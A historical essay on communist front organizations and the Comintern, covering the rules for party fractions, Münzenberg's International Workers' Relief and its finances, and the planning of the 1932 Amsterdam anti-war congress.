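# Communist front organizations, fellow travelers and the Popular Front

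## What a front organization was and how it was run

A communist front was an organization with a broad public cause, such as famine relief, peace or the defense of political prisoners, that a communist party or its international headquarters in Moscow directed without fully saying so. Most people who joined one were not communists. They gave money, signed appeals and sat on committees because they cared about the cause, and many did not know who set the organization's policy. Communists called these groups "mass organizations" or "sympathizing organizations". Fronts flourished from the early 1920s to the 1950s.

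The Popular Front was an alliance against fascism that communist parties offered to socialists and liberals from 1935. Despite its name, it was not a front organization, because communist parties joined under their own names and their partners knew who they were dealing with. Front organizations existed for more than a decade before the Popular Front and continued after it ended.

### The Comintern and its changes of line

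The headquarters was the Communist International, or Comintern, which Lenin and the Russian communists founded in Moscow in March 1919 to bring about revolution across the world. National communist parties were its "sections". Between world congresses an Executive Committee in Moscow issued decisions that the sections had to carry out. Communists called the policy in force at a given time the line, and it changed several times:

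- 1921: the united front. With revolution in western Europe receding, communists were to seek joint action with other workers' organizations, or with the members of those organizations over their leaders' heads.
- 1928: "class against class". The Executive adopted this line in February and a world congress endorsed it that summer. Social democrats, the moderate socialists, became the main enemy.
- 1935: the Popular Front, which the Comintern adopted at its Seventh Congress.
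- August 1939: Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact, and communist parties dropped the call for an alliance against Hitler.
- June 1941: Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the parties returned to supporting the war against Hitler.
- May 1943: the Comintern's leaders dissolved it.

These dates matter because communists in the fronts had to follow the party line. A British trade unionist who joined a committee in 1926 to work alongside communists could find two years later that those same communists counted the Labour Party among their chief opponents, even if nothing had changed within the committee itself.

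Even when the Comintern openly offered to work with social democrats, it had a purpose it did not state. In *The Communist International 1919-1943*, the editor Jane Degras quotes Grigory Zinoviev, then head of the Comintern, telling its Executive in 1923 that the united front was a strategic manoeuvre, which consisted in appealing to "people who, we know in advance, will not go along with us". The social democratic leaders had more popular support than the Comintern had expected, and a public refusal from them would help it win over their followers.

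### Lenin's loose organizations and Kuusinen's solar system

Accounts of the front usually begin with Lenin's pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). Lenin argued that workers needed trade unions, which should be as broad as possible and as public as conditions allowed, while revolutionaries needed a small organization of professionals, as secret as possible. Concentrating the secret work in the small organization would help the many others, which could then be "as loose and as public as possible" (in the translation hosted by Fordham University). He gave as examples trade unions, workers' circles for self-education and for reading illegal literature, and socialist and democratic circles for the rest of the population.

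In the pamphlet, Lenin also argued that unions should be open to everyone. Some socialists wanted unions for socialists only, but he objected that this would shrink the party's reach: "The broader these organisations, the broader will be our influence over them." Part of that influence was to come from socialist members deliberately trying to influence their fellow workers. Lenin even thought that a compact group of reliable workers, in touch with the secret organization, could do everything a union did without any formal membership.

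This is recognizably the later pattern of a small core with a wide organization around it, but the circumstances were very different. The tsar's government banned workers' associations and treated strikes as crimes, and Lenin wanted secrecy from the police. He explicitly limited the advice to "absolutist Russia" and added that in countries with political liberty the difference between a union and a socialist party was clear enough. The historian Lars Lih, in *Scotching the myths about Lenin's 'What is to be done'*, likewise treats the pamphlet's policy suggestions as specific to their time. In the 1920s the Comintern used a similar arrangement in countries such as Britain and France, where the party was legal and the core was hidden mostly from the organization's own members. In Poland, where the party was illegal, concealment still served to protect it from the police.

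A second precursor was the German Social Democratic Party. John Riddell (2021), in *Comintern Outreach*, notes that many socialist parties before 1914, particularly the German one, had surrounded themselves with related organizations. The Comintern took over the youth and women's movements from the prewar socialist movement. By the mid-1920s it also had international bodies for trade unions, sport, peasants, co-operatives, relief and aid to prisoners.

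Not all the organizations linked to the Comintern were fronts, and their degree of independence has to be established case by case. The Communist Youth International was openly communist, as its name shows. Riddell describes the trade union international as formally independent but in reality closely tied to the Comintern. The women's movement was a wing of the Comintern's Executive. International Workers' Relief, which began as a response to famine in Soviet Russia, had an autonomous structure and kept its headquarters in Berlin.

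Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who had fled to Moscow after the revolution in Finland was defeated in 1918, gave the Comintern's own statement of the idea in the spring of 1926. In a report to the Executive on work among the masses, he complained that the parties kept winning influence in campaigns and then losing it, and compared their work to that of Sisyphus. To help them keep that influence between campaigns, he proposed "a whole solar system of organisations and smaller committees" around the party. He named International Workers' Relief and International Red Aid, the prisoners' organization, as existing examples.

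A qualification followed in brackets: the smaller organizations would work under the party's influence, "not under mechanical leadership". Accounts of the speech often omit it. Degras, for example, summarizes the speech as a call for a "planetary system" under the party's "direct influence".

How much Kuusinen's qualification meant is debatable. On a generous reading, it meant that the organizations would have some independence, and a relief committee that openly took orders from a party office would have been of little use to anybody. But Kuusinen was describing only the party's relation to the organizations. The Comintern had already laid down written rules for the party's relation to the communists inside them.

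### The rule on fractions

A fraction was the group of party members inside an organization that was not the party's own. The Executive issued its instructions on fractions on 4 February 1924, and Degras prints long extracts. Communists had to form a fraction in any body where at least three of them were members. The listed bodies included trade unions, co-operatives, educational societies, sports clubs, committees of the unemployed, town councils and parliaments. Each fraction answered to the party committee at its own level, so a fraction in a local branch answered to the town committee and one in a national body answered to the central committee.

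The Communist fraction had to discuss in advance every question pending in the organization. Once it reached a decision, all its members had to speak and vote for it at the organization's meetings or face party discipline. The party had to agree before Communists could stand for the governing committee or be replaced on it. The party committee could send people into the fraction and recall them.

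The rules left the fraction some freedom in day-to-day work. Under the 1924 text, party committees were not to meddle in current business, and under fuller rules for trade unions, which the Executive endorsed in March 1926, they were to allow as much initiative as possible. The same rules let the party committee annul any fraction decision and dismiss fraction leaders at any time, provided it gave an explanation. The Executive seems to have worried that its own people would come to side with the organizations they worked in. It warned in 1924 that the more important a fraction's position in a national body, the stronger its tendency to act independently.

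Binding votes were not unusual in themselves. Links' *Party organization in Lenin's Comintern*, an article in a socialist journal, describes the principle, democratic centralism, as everyone taking part in the decision, directly or through elected leaders, and then helping to carry it out. Members of parliament vote with their parties on much the same basis. In a front, however, the people who made the binding decision were a minority of the organization, and they answered to a committee that the other members had not elected and might not know about.

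Suppose five communists on a committee of fifteen have agreed on their position beforehand, while the other ten arrive undecided and each is equally likely to vote either way. The five need only three more votes for a majority, and they will get them about 95 times in 100. If the other ten had also met beforehand and agreed to oppose the proposal, the five would lose every time. The method therefore works best when the other members do not know that the communist fraction exists, because they then have no reason to organize.

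The rules did not require members to hide. The 1926 text on unions assumed that workers could often tell who the communists were, since it warned that workers would hold the whole party responsible for what any one communist said. It also told communists to work within the union's constitution. In a more general resolution of the same month, on consolidating the party's influence, however, the aim was a broad left-wing movement "inseparably bound to the more or less invisible communist fraction". The two texts, both printed in Degras, suggest that visibility was a matter of convenience, decided according to the organization.

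### How to build a front

The procedure below combines the Comintern's instructions, which do not set out one standard method, with the usual practice of front organizations. Individual fronts skipped steps or took them in a different order.

A front organization began with a cause that people outside the party already cared about. The March 1926 resolution recommended a "sympathizing mass organization for specific purposes" and mentioned peace leagues, associations against imperial rule in Asia, and societies of workers friendly to the new Russia. A narrow purpose was attractive because a pacifist and a communist could both want to prevent a war without agreeing about anything else.

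The next group, the sponsors, were well-known people who lent their names but usually did not run anything. A novelist or scientist on the letterhead gave strangers a reason to trust the appeal. Degras records an early example from about the start of 1923, when the German communist Klara Zetkin and the French novelist Henri Barbusse were joint secretaries of an international committee against war and fascism.

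The organizers then needed somebody to do the work, and in the usual account they gave the secretary's post to a party member. This step has the weakest support in the written rules. The extracts from 1924 and 1926 give the party control over which communists stood for office, but they do not reserve any particular office for a communist. The post was plainly worth having, since a secretary draws up the agenda, keeps the address list and answers letters between meetings, while a famous chairman may turn up twice a year. Whether a party member actually held it needs to be checked in each case.

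The fraction prepared before any congress or large meeting. Under the 1926 rules for unions, party committees had to see to the choice of delegates, have draft resolutions ready, and call the fraction together before the proceedings opened. During the congress the fraction elected a small bureau to deal with whatever came up. Ordinary delegates would arrive to find a resolution already drafted and several speakers ready to support it.

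The resolution on influence told communists to bring the most active outsiders in any campaign, including social democrats, into local committees that could serve as footholds for later campaigns. This was Kuusinen's way to avoid starting over each time. In *Theses on the Organisational Structure of the Party* (International Press Correspondence, 1925), the Comintern repeated the order to build fractions in all mass organizations. It expected members to spread the party's slogans and to report back on the mood of the people they worked among.

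Finally, a front could grow by taking in existing organizations. The 1926 resolution allowed collective membership and called on each party's central committee to agree which fronts should invite trade unions to join as a body. A union branch with five hundred members could then add all of them to a front's total by a single vote, including those who had not attended. Affiliated membership figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people had chosen to join.

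Osip Piatnitsky, who sat in the Comintern's secretariat, reported in *Achievements and Immediate Tasks in Organisation* (1927) that the British party had 12,000 members in October 1926. A few months later the Minority Movement, the opposition that communists promoted inside the British unions, held a conference whose delegates represented organizations with 1,080,000 members, or ninety for every communist. Yet during the long miners' dispute of 1926, he wrote, neither the party nor the Minority Movement could get the union executives to pass resolutions to assist the miners, because they had no majority in any single union.

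Piatnitsky was writing for other communists and had no motive to play down the party's success, so the complaint deserves some trust. He blamed much of the trouble on the party's small membership. The British unions, co-operatives and local Labour parties had about as many branches as the party had members, and a single communist often attended a branch meeting and moved resolutions on every item of the agenda. The rule required at least three people for a fraction, so one communist could not form one. He also reported that fractions, of which there had recently been only a few, now existed in most countries, and that the question had become how to make them work. The rules of 1924 and 1926 are good evidence of what the Comintern wanted but much weaker evidence of what happened in an average branch.

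### Fellow travelers, innocents and useful idiots

Leon Trotsky used the term "fellow traveler" (*poputchik* in Russian) in *Literature and Revolution* (1923) for writers who accepted the revolution without being communists. He considered it an open question how far any of them would follow the revolution. The term did not imply that anyone had fooled them. In the West it came to cover anyone outside the party who supported the Soviet Union or many communist causes, whether or not they knew of any party guidance.

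The evidence for "Innocents' clubs" is much weaker. Writers commonly credit the phrase to Willi Münzenberg, the German communist who founded International Workers' Relief, as a private joke about his own organizations. They usually give no date and cite no text of his, so the attribution is hearsay. A similar phrase has a date and a named witness. Bogdan Raditsa, who had served in Tito's government in Yugoslavia before leaving for New York, wrote in *Reader's Digest* in 1946 that Yugoslav communists called democrats who collaborated with them *korisne budale*. Raditsa translated this as "useful innocents", though "useful fools" is closer. His account is one man's recollection of Yugoslavia in the 1940s, published after he had broken with the communists there.

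Nobody has found the phrase "useful idiots" in Lenin's works. The columnist William Safire searched for it in 1987 with the help of a librarian at the Library of Congress, and also asked the Soviet news agency and the American Communist Party, but found nothing. A British periodical had printed the English words in 1864, before Lenin was born. They appeared in their Cold War sense in *The New York Times* in June 1948, in a report that cited an Italian social democratic newspaper on the socialists who had allied themselves with the communists. In 1959, 35 years after Lenin's death, an American congressman placed an editorial in the *Congressional Record* that credited the phrase to him. An Attorney General and the chief investigator of the House Committee on Un-American Activities also misattributed Kuusinen's "solar system" to Lenin.

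The insults also make poor labels, because using them means assuming what a person knew. "Witting" and "unwitting" are more useful terms, and they distinguish supporters who knew who directed the organization from those who did not.

### Four things a front could hide

That distinction is still too coarse without specifying what the supporter knew. A front could conceal any of several things, including the sympathies of its leading figures, the source of its money, the direction of its policy, and the ultimate aim of those who directed it, while being open about the rest.

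Front organizations were often open about their sympathies. Anyone who joined a society of friends of the new Russia would have expected to meet admirers of the Soviet Union there. But knowing that a group's secretary was a communist is not enough to establish who made its decisions, since communists could also join a committee on their own initiative.

The main questions about a front's money are who paid the rent, the printer and the secretary's wages, and from whom this was hidden. In 1902 Lenin suggested collecting workers' contributions with coupons that bore the stamp of a well-known secret organization, or publishing the accounts in code in an illegal newspaper. This would have hidden the recipient from the police but not from the donors. A front that took a subsidy from Moscow and described it as small donations deceived its own supporters. A secret subsidy does not prove control,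 however, and an organization funded by honest collections could still take instructions.

Whether an organization was a front depended on who settled its policy and where. Members had trouble seeing this, because the communist fraction worked through real meetings and real votes. The method was no secret, though. The Comintern published the 1924 instructions in its press bulletin within three weeks, and Kuusinen's speech in the same bulletin in April 1926. A careful reader could have learned from the bulletin that communists organized fractions wherever they could, but not whether there was one on the committee that had just asked for his signature.

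The Comintern's ultimate aim was public, since it adopted and published a programme of world revolution in 1928. A front concealed that aim by leaving it out of its own appeals. It is disputed whether the Comintern still had this aim in later years. Riddell argues that the congress of 1935 in effect gave up socialist revolution as the Comintern's guiding goal. If so, a front had less to conceal about revolution in 1936 than in 1926. The Comintern still promoted the defense of the Soviet Union, as every part of it had from the start, and a supporter might not have guessed how much else would have to give way to that goal.

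## Famine relief: the International Workers' Relief, 1921–1935

The International Workers' Relief (*Internationale Arbeiterhilfe*) began in 1921 as an emergency collection for famine victims in Soviet Russia. By the end of the decade it had a film studio in Moscow, and its leader, Willi Münzenberg, ran a group of newspapers from Berlin. Cold War writers on communist fronts treated it as the prototype. But Münzenberg and many of his staff were openly communist, and historians still disagree about whether to call it a front.

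### Münzenberg and the appeal of 1921

Münzenberg (1889–1940) came from Erfurt in central Germany, where he worked in a shoe factory before moving to Switzerland at 20. In Zürich he became secretary of an international bureau of socialist youth groups and often met Lenin, who was in exile there. According to the historian Kasper Braskén's *The International Workers' Relief, Communism, and Transnational Solidarity*, the Swiss jailed Münzenberg as an anti-war agitator and expelled him in November 1918. He joined the new German Communist Party, spent five months in prison after the failed rising of January 1919, and then led the Communist Youth International from Berlin with considerable independence. The Comintern ended this arrangement in July 1921, just as news of the famine was spreading.

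Drought had struck a country already worn down by seven years of war, revolution and grain requisitions. At the end of 1922 Münzenberg put the dead at about three million. Later estimates are higher. The International Institute of Social History's *Workers International Relief* gives five million, and Patenaude and Ertz's *American Relief Administration in Soviet Russia* gives more than six million. The novelist Maxim Gorky appealed to the West for help in July 1921, and on 2 August Lenin appealed to the workers of the world.

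Accounts differ on whose idea the organization was. Riddell, in *'International Workers Aid' 1921–37*, traces it to a letter that Zinoviev sent Münzenberg during the Comintern's congress that summer. Sean McMeekin's biography *The Red Millionaire* (2003), the most hostile account of Münzenberg's career, attributes it to a direct order from Lenin. Münzenberg preferred to say that workers in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands had started collecting before any party asked them to. That may well be true of the collections, but the Comintern created the committee that took charge of them, and Braskén lists "Foreign Committee for Russian Relief of the Communist International" among its names.

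The committee issued its first proclamation on 12 August 1921 and held its first conference in Berlin a month later. Klara Zetkin was its chairman and Münzenberg its general secretary. Münzenberg first tried, on the advice of the Comintern's Executive, to arrange a joint campaign with the social democratic parties and unions. Two conferences in Berlin failed, and joint committees in Italy and Czechoslovakia broke up within months over who would decide how to spend the money. The communist committees then went directly to the factories and union branches.

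### How much relief it brought

The basic figures come from Münzenberg's *Report on Workers' Relief* (1922), a speech to the Comintern's Fourth Congress. He said the communist committees had raised over $2.5 million in money, goods and valuables and had shipped about 30,000 tons of food and other supplies. By his count, they had fully fed between 200,000 and 220,000 people during the famine months and were still supporting 14,000 children in homes. He admitted that some colleagues in the famine area had not kept exact statistics, so the number of people fed is approximate.

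The American Relief Administration, a private organization led by the future president Herbert Hoover, ran a far larger relief effort. *Herbert Hoover in the USSR*, an admiring account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that it fed 10.5 million people a day with some 300 Americans and 120,000 Russians. EBSCO's *Russian Famine Relief Act of 1921* gives about eleven million over 22 months. By these figures, Hoover's organization fed roughly fifty times as many people as Münzenberg's committees. In his own speech, Münzenberg put all foreign relief up to August 1922 at 33 million poods of grain, or about 540,000 metric tons. His 30,000 tons would be between 5 and 6 percent of that.

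Later accounts also overstate Münzenberg's figures. Riddell says the organization raised half as much as the Soviet government put into heavy industry in the same period. In the speech, that comparison uses the $5 million that workers of every kind collected "directly or indirectly", twice what the communist committees raised.

The International Workers' Relief was more impressive as a fundraiser. According to Münzenberg, a Swiss campaign by 250,000 trade unionists and social democrats raised 80,000 francs, while the committee of a Communist Party with a few thousand members raised 540,000. He also told the congress of Dutch women who gave up their wedding rings and of children who sold their pencils. He had every reason to choose touching stories, but the Swiss figures suggest that many people outside the party did give, since its members could hardly have given all of that money themselves.

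He told the congress that some German comrades had treated the campaign as charity, and that nothing could be more mistaken: "Its primary importance is political not charitable." The historian Masha Fedorova argues in *Radical Relief* that Hoover's American Relief Administration wanted the Soviet market for American farm surpluses, and that it and its left-wing rivals clashed more over economic interests than over how to relieve suffering.

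### Where an American donor's dollar went

The best financial records come from the American branch, Friends of Soviet Russia, which communists founded in New York in August 1921. Tim Davenport's *Organizational History* of the group, on the Marxists Internet Archive, puts its income at about $250,000 in the first two months and another $500,000 over the following year, plus clothing worth $300,000. The group printed each donor's name and the amount given in its magazine, along with audited accounts.

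The accounts in Soviet Russia Pictorial (1923), the magazine's successor, run from 9 August 1921 to 30 November 1922:

| | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the national office | $771,433 | 100% |
| Office expenses | $38,291 | 5.0% |
| Publicity and appeals | $114,761 | 14.9% |
| Spent on relief | $607,049 | 78.7% |
| Balance in hand | $11,333 | 1.5% |

On these figures, about 20 cents in the dollar went on running the office and fundraising. The true share was a little higher, because the relief line includes $18,021 of conference expenses, and the agency that bought the food kept up to 3 percent for its own office and for recruiting affiliates. Adding these costs brings the total to about 24 percent, close to Davenport's round figure of a quarter.

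According to the accounts, some of the publicity was used not for fundraising but to spread "friendly information" about Soviet Russia and, later, to promote a company that was to set up clothing factories there. Donors could have learned this from the small print, but those who put a dollar in a tin at a union meeting probably would not have known.

In the summer of 1922 Abraham Cahan, the socialist editor of *The Jewish Daily Forward*, accused Friends of Soviet Russia of extravagance and of spending famine money on communist propaganda. The group appointed five outsiders to investigate, among them Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union and the socialist Norman Thomas. Cahan refused to deal with a committee chosen by the people he had accused, and its members conceded that an independently appointed one might have been better. One of the five did not sign the conclusions because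 his law partner had since gone to work for the group.

Baldwin, Thomas and colleagues (1922), in *Report of the Investigating Committee of Five*, put overheads at 20 to 25 cents in the dollar, which they did not think high for a new emergency campaign. They found no evidence that anyone had diverted relief money. Communist papers had received less than $5,000 of the nearly $17,000 spent on newspaper advertising. One large item that did need explaining was the $7,500 of "conference expenses" paid to the lawyer Frank P. Walsh as a fee for a confidential trip to Russia.

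Cahan had a stronger case about the staff. Most of the 41 paid organizers were members or known sympathizers of the Workers' Party, the communists' legal party, and some did party work on their travels in what the treasurer called their "free time". Relief donations therefore paid the wages and fares of party activists, even if every dollar they collected reached the office. The committee recommended that the group forbid the practice.

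The audit is limited too, because it covers only the national office. More than 200 local branches deducted their own expenses before sending money on, and Baldwin and colleagues acknowledged that some branches might have misused funds. A New York accountant also could not follow the money once it reached Europe. But only $54,788, or 7 percent of income, went to Münzenberg's committee in Berlin, because the American group bought and shipped most of its supplies through its own agent.

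### Newspapers, films and 15 million members

By late 1922 the famine was easing, and Münzenberg asked the Comintern to let him carry on with "economic help" to Soviet industry and farming. Lenin supported him and, in a letter of December 1922, *To Comrade Münzenberg, Secretary of the International Workers' Aid* (Lenin, 1924), called the first farms and workshops very promising beginnings. The organization had three farms near Kazan and a fishery at Astrakhan, and its enterprises had at times employed 30,000 people. It was also selling bonds to raise a million-dollar loan, and the Deutsche Bank bought some of them.

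The International Workers' Relief soon also took up other causes. In 1923 it opened soup kitchens and children's homes in Germany, where inflation had destroyed the value of wages. It also supported strikers. After police shot demonstrators in Shanghai in May 1925, it ran a "Hands off China" campaign, which led to the 1927 Brussels congress against imperialism.

The organization began publishing almost at once, launching an illustrated monthly about Soviet Russia in the autumn of 1921 that sold about 10,000 copies. The monthly became the *Arbeiter-Illustrierte-Zeitung* (Workers' Illustrated Newspaper), later a weekly and now best known for John Heartfield's photomontages against Hitler. In the paper's 1929 survey, three quarters of its readers were manual workers. Although McMeekin accuses Münzenberg of inflating his circulation figures, he gives the paper 350,000 copies a week by 1928, according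 to Michael Scammell's review of his book in The New York Review of Books. That made it the second-largest illustrated magazine in Berlin. Münzenberg's evening daily, *Welt am Abend*, sold 180,000 copies and his morning paper 80,000. The organization also had book clubs, a publishing house, and the Moscow film studio Mezhrabpom, named after the organization's Russian acronym. In 1926 it brought Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin* to Germany.

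The claim of 15 million members is much less reliable than the circulation figures. Münzenberg (1926), in *Five Years of Workers International Relief*, wrote that more than 15 million men and women belonged "either individually or collectively". Eight million of them were Russian trade unionists, whose unions had affiliated as a body in a state where the Communist Party ran the unions. Another 600,000 were Japanese trade unionists who had joined in the same way. That leaves fewer than six and a half million for the rest of the world, including an Indian union federation for which he gave no number. He did not say how many people had joined individually.

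The same article put the money raised in five years at £2 million or more. That is about sixpence a year for each of 15 million members. Braskén, who is sympathetic to the organization, says Germany was one of the few places where it built a mass following across party lines.

### McMeekin's charges and Braskén's defense

McMeekin read Münzenberg's correspondence with the Comintern in the Moscow archives, which opened after the Cold War. By his account, the food relief was "the merest trickle", the industrial projects in Russia collapsed through fraud, mismanagement and debt, and Münzenberg kept going by skimming money from the American committees. The newspapers, films and book clubs lost money year after year, and Soviet subsidies covered the losses.

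Münzenberg's own figures show that the point about scale is right. The business losses are also believable, and he supplied some of the evidence for them. He told the 1922 congress that the three Kazan farms had produced enough to feed "over 100 children", a tiny return. He also said that the material side of the loan, whose bonds were sold to rebuild Russian industry, was secondary to reaching people on whom ordinary communist propaganda made no impression.

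The charge about American money is harder to reconcile with the accounts. A review of McMeekin's book in the National Observer (2004) quotes him as saying that Friends of Soviet Russia had given $125,000 to Münzenberg's cause before Münzenberg had raised $10,000 in Europe. But the audited statement shows less than half that amount going to Berlin up to November 1922. McMeekin may have counted food shipments or money sent by another route. The American group had stopped sending money to Berlin by the summer of 1922, so any large-scale skimming must have happened before then or after the accounts end.

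Reviewers have also questioned what the losses prove. Scammell points out that Münzenberg was not trying to make a profit but spending Comintern money on publicity, and spending heavily. Grutchfield (2005), in *Comintern Con-Man*, largely accepts McMeekin's findings but wants a comparison with ordinary German firms, many of which also did badly in the inflation and the slump. He also finds it inconsistent that McMeekin blames Münzenberg for turning German workers against the Social Democrats when the workers should have been fighting Hitler, yet argues that hardly anyone was listening.

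Braskén objects to treating the organization as a front, which in the usual Cold War definition hides its connection with communism. This one was open about it. It boasted that Lenin had initiated it, and from 1924 its general secretary sat in the German parliament as a Communist. Braskén thinks it attracted people who already sympathized with the Soviet Union or with workers elsewhere, and gave them a way to act on that sympathy without joining the party. He points out that international solidarity did not originate in Moscow. Tens of thousands came to the organization's International Solidarity Day in Berlin in 1931, and he sees no reason to suppose that anyone had lured them there.

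Braskén's argument is persuasive about the supporters. In the United States, Friends of Soviet Russia received 1,225 contributions averaging about seven dollars in the first half of December 1922, which does not look like a cover for a subsidy. The argument is less persuasive about the leadership, since donors' solidarity could be real even if others decided how to use it. Braskén himself concedes that secrecy played a part and that dependence on the Soviet Union was of "supreme importance".

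### Who controlled it, and who knew

Riddell writes that the International Workers' Relief had no organizational link with the Comintern. He cites the historian E. H. Carr, who found that it was almost alone among such bodies in escaping "day-to-day control" by Comintern officials. Good evidence supports this degree of independence. Münzenberg's friendship with Lenin protected him from the German party leaders, and Scammell notes that after 1923 he often started campaigns by himself and got approval later. When Nikolai Bukharin, by then a leading figure in the Comintern, asked what support he needed for the League against Imperialism, which campaigned for colonial independence, Münzenberg replied, "Only that no one gets in our way."

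Münzenberg could start campaigns, but this does not mean he could choose policy. In 1922 he had to ask a Comintern congress whether the work could continue. From 1923 to 1933 his speeches and publications kept to the party line, including the attacks on Social Democrats after 1928, and Grutchfield thinks he would have lost his papers had he departed from it. Riddell sees the organization's steady opposition to fascism as a sign of autonomy. But a paper could attack Hitler and the Social Democrats in the same issue, so this opposition shows at most a difference of emphasis.

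Supporters' ability to find out about communist control depended on where they lived. In Russia the organization handed out food in the name of the Comintern. In the United States, Baldwin and colleagues thought anyone could see from the letterhead of Friends of Soviet Russia that Workers' Party members controlled it. The Marxists Internet Archive's list of its officers and advisers includes prominent communists such as James P. Cannon and William Z. Foster. But supporters could not have learned from the letterhead that the underground Communist Party called the group "the B" in its own papers. In Japan the concealment went much further. Münzenberg told the 1922 congress that the relief associations there, which included trade unions and even a middle-class women's league, were "controlled secretly by the Communist Party".

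The Comintern printed that speech in its press bulletin. Four years later, in the same bulletin, Münzenberg called it a "fairy-tale" that his organization was merely another Comintern manoeuvre. German workers had often heard this claim by then, since the Social Democrats had made membership in it grounds for expulsion. The workers could not check the subsidies, which did not fully come to light until the archives opened.

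The Nazis destroyed the Berlin headquarters in 1933, and Münzenberg escaped to Paris, where he kept campaigning until he broke with Moscow later in the decade. The picture weekly moved to Prague, and its circulation fell to 12,000. Within a few months of the Comintern's 1935 congress, communist authorities in Moscow shut the organization down. Riddell thinks its campaigns against colonial rule had become awkward now that the Comintern wanted allies in the governing classes of Britain and France, though the loss of the German section, by far the strongest, might be reason enough. Historians disagree on whether the Comintern's secretariat or the Central Committee of the Soviet party made the decision. It was confidential, so the members cannot have voted on it.

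## Peace committees, from Amsterdam in 1932 to the Stockholm Appeal of 1950

The peace committees that communists organized from 1932 asked supporters mainly for their names, whereas the International Workers' Relief had asked mainly for money. The committees put these names on letterheads, on manifestos and eventually on a petition with hundreds of millions of signatures. The first large venture was a congress in Amsterdam in August 1932. The Comintern's confidential instructions for it have survived, so historians can compare the organizers' plan with what the delegates saw.

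### The public call and the men behind it

The French novelists Romain Rolland and Henri Barbusse called for the Amsterdam congress in the spring of 1932. Barbusse, who wrote the war novel *Under Fire*, belonged to the Communist Party, but Rolland, a Nobel laureate famous for opposing the First World War, did not. Their international committee included Albert Einstein, Upton Sinclair, Theodore Dreiser, Maxim Gorky and the widow of the Chinese leader Sun Yat-sen.

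Degras names Willi Münzenberg as the instigator of the congress, and Münzenberg told his superiors the same. *Das macht das stärkste Ross kaputt* (Müller, 2010) prints a letter of July 1933 in which he reminds Piatnitsky, who handled the Comintern's money and staff, that he submitted the first proposals for the congress and organized the Rolland and Barbusse appeal at the same time. Münzenberg had a motive to claim credit, since he was complaining that others had since pushed him aside, but Piatnitsky would probably have known if the claim was false. Münzenberg's partner, Babette Gross, later wrote that his office spent $38,000 on the congress and settled the account with Piatnitsky in Moscow.

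The Soviet government had reason to want a peace movement in 1932, because Japan had invaded Manchuria the previous September and brought its army to the Soviet border. According to Degras, the Comintern interpreted almost every international event of the time as preparation for an attack on the Soviet Union. When Britain proposed a new trade agreement, communists discussed it as a first step towards breaking off trade. When France negotiated a non-aggression pact with Moscow, which it signed that November, the Comintern said in its journal that the French were hiding their plans for war. Japan was a real danger, but the Western powers were not preparing a joint attack.

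Communist publications advertised a congress against "imperialist war", while notices elsewhere used only the word "war". Pacifists opposed all wars, but the communist wording did not rule out revolution or a war to defend the Soviet Union.

Some of the sharpest criticism at the time came from communists the party had expelled. Trotsky (1932) thought the Comintern should have made an open offer to the social democratic parties and unions. He called it monstrous that the Comintern had left the initiative to two writers he regarded as pacifists. Shachtman (1932), an American follower of Trotsky, described a preparatory conference in New York at which party members praised pacifists and loudly endorsed a resolution from a committee of liberals. Both men were hostile to the party, but anyone who read their accounts before the congress would have had a fair idea of who was organizing it.

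### The confidential plan for the congress

The instructions that Müller prints are dated 6 July 1932 and headed "strictly confidential". They created an "inner commission" to lead both the communist delegates and the congress as a whole. A member of the German party's political bureau was to chair it, and Münzenberg was to be one of its two secretaries. The other members were to come from the Soviet delegation, the communist trade union international and various national parties.

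The delegates would see a presidium of 76 writers, scientists, workers and representatives of national committees. This presidium was to elect a smaller executive commission, which would handle the business of the congress together with the inner commission. The organizers had to secure a majority on the executive commission "without fail". They proposed nine members: Rolland, Barbusse, Gorky, the British trade unionist Tom Mann, Münzenberg, two men listed as Beguschewitsch and Nejedli, and two workers "close to us". Barbusse, Mann and Münzenberg were communists, and with the two workers they made a majority of five, even without Gorky, a loyal supporter of the Soviet government.

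The inner commission was to meet on 24 August, a day before the official bureau and three days before the congress opened. The instructions also settled most of the program. Rolland was to open the congress and Barbusse to give the main report. Well-known intellectuals would then alternate as speakers with workers, preferably from arms factories, chemical plants and shipping. Münzenberg and the Czech communist Bohumír Šmeral were to answer any attacks from social democrats, anarchists or pacifists. Šmeral was to attend as the delegate of some minor mass organization. The inner commission would draw up the list for the permanent committee that the congress was to elect, and nominate its three secretaries in advance.

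The congress did not go entirely as planned. Egido León (1987) recounts in *El pacifismo obrero durante la II República* that Geneva had refused to host it and that the British government would not guarantee that delegates could enter and leave the country. The Dutch government let the congress meet but refused visas to Gorky and the Soviet delegation. Rolland was ill and sent a message, so Barbusse presided. The permanent committee had 141 members by Degras's count, about twice the planned number. Georgi Dimitrov, a Bulgarian communist whom the instructions did not mention, took charge of the communists present and never spoke in public. The permanent secretariat went to Paris as planned, with Barbusse at its head.

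### Who came to Amsterdam

Degras puts attendance at 2,195, of whom 830 represented communist organizations and 682 came from organizations belonging to the communist trade union international. If she counted nobody twice, 69 percent of those present came from communist-led organizations. The Comintern later reported 3,000 delegates, most of them pacifists. It may have been counting the closing rally, which drew more than 3,000 people according to *Internationaal anti-oorlogscongres*, a Dutch account. Even out of 3,000, the 1,512 people in Degras's two groups would have been just over half. Some of the trade unionists may have belonged to no party, but that would not make them pacifists.

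The cover of the American edition of the congress report, quoted in the UHM Library catalogue, carried a larger claim of 2,196 delegates "representing 30,000,000 people", which is nearly 14,000 people per delegate.

The pacifists who did attend almost certainly understood the politics of the meeting. A writer in the journal of WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that many had come in response to Rolland and Barbusse. They rejected some speakers' call to "turn imperialist war into civil war" but agreed to cooperate because they thought the danger of war made it necessary. Rolland knew that communists were running the committee and objected to the control Münzenberg had assumed over it, so Müller's description of the prominent sponsors as trusting figureheads is too simple for him at least. He may not have known, however, that the communists had planned in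 advance who would outvote him.

The manifesto declared that war had already begun in China and was moving towards the Soviet Union. Degras quotes the French party leader Maurice Thorez, who wrote afterwards that the important thing was "to make sure of communist direction of this mass movement". Evidently he did not think the congress had secured that direction.

### The World Committee against War and Fascism

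Hitler came to power five months after the Amsterdam congress. In June 1933 communists organized a European anti-fascist congress at the Salle Pleyel, a concert hall in Paris. On 20 August its committee merged with the Amsterdam committee to form the World Committee against War and Fascism. The new body worked alongside a relief committee for the victims of German fascism, which Münzenberg's network had founded that spring.

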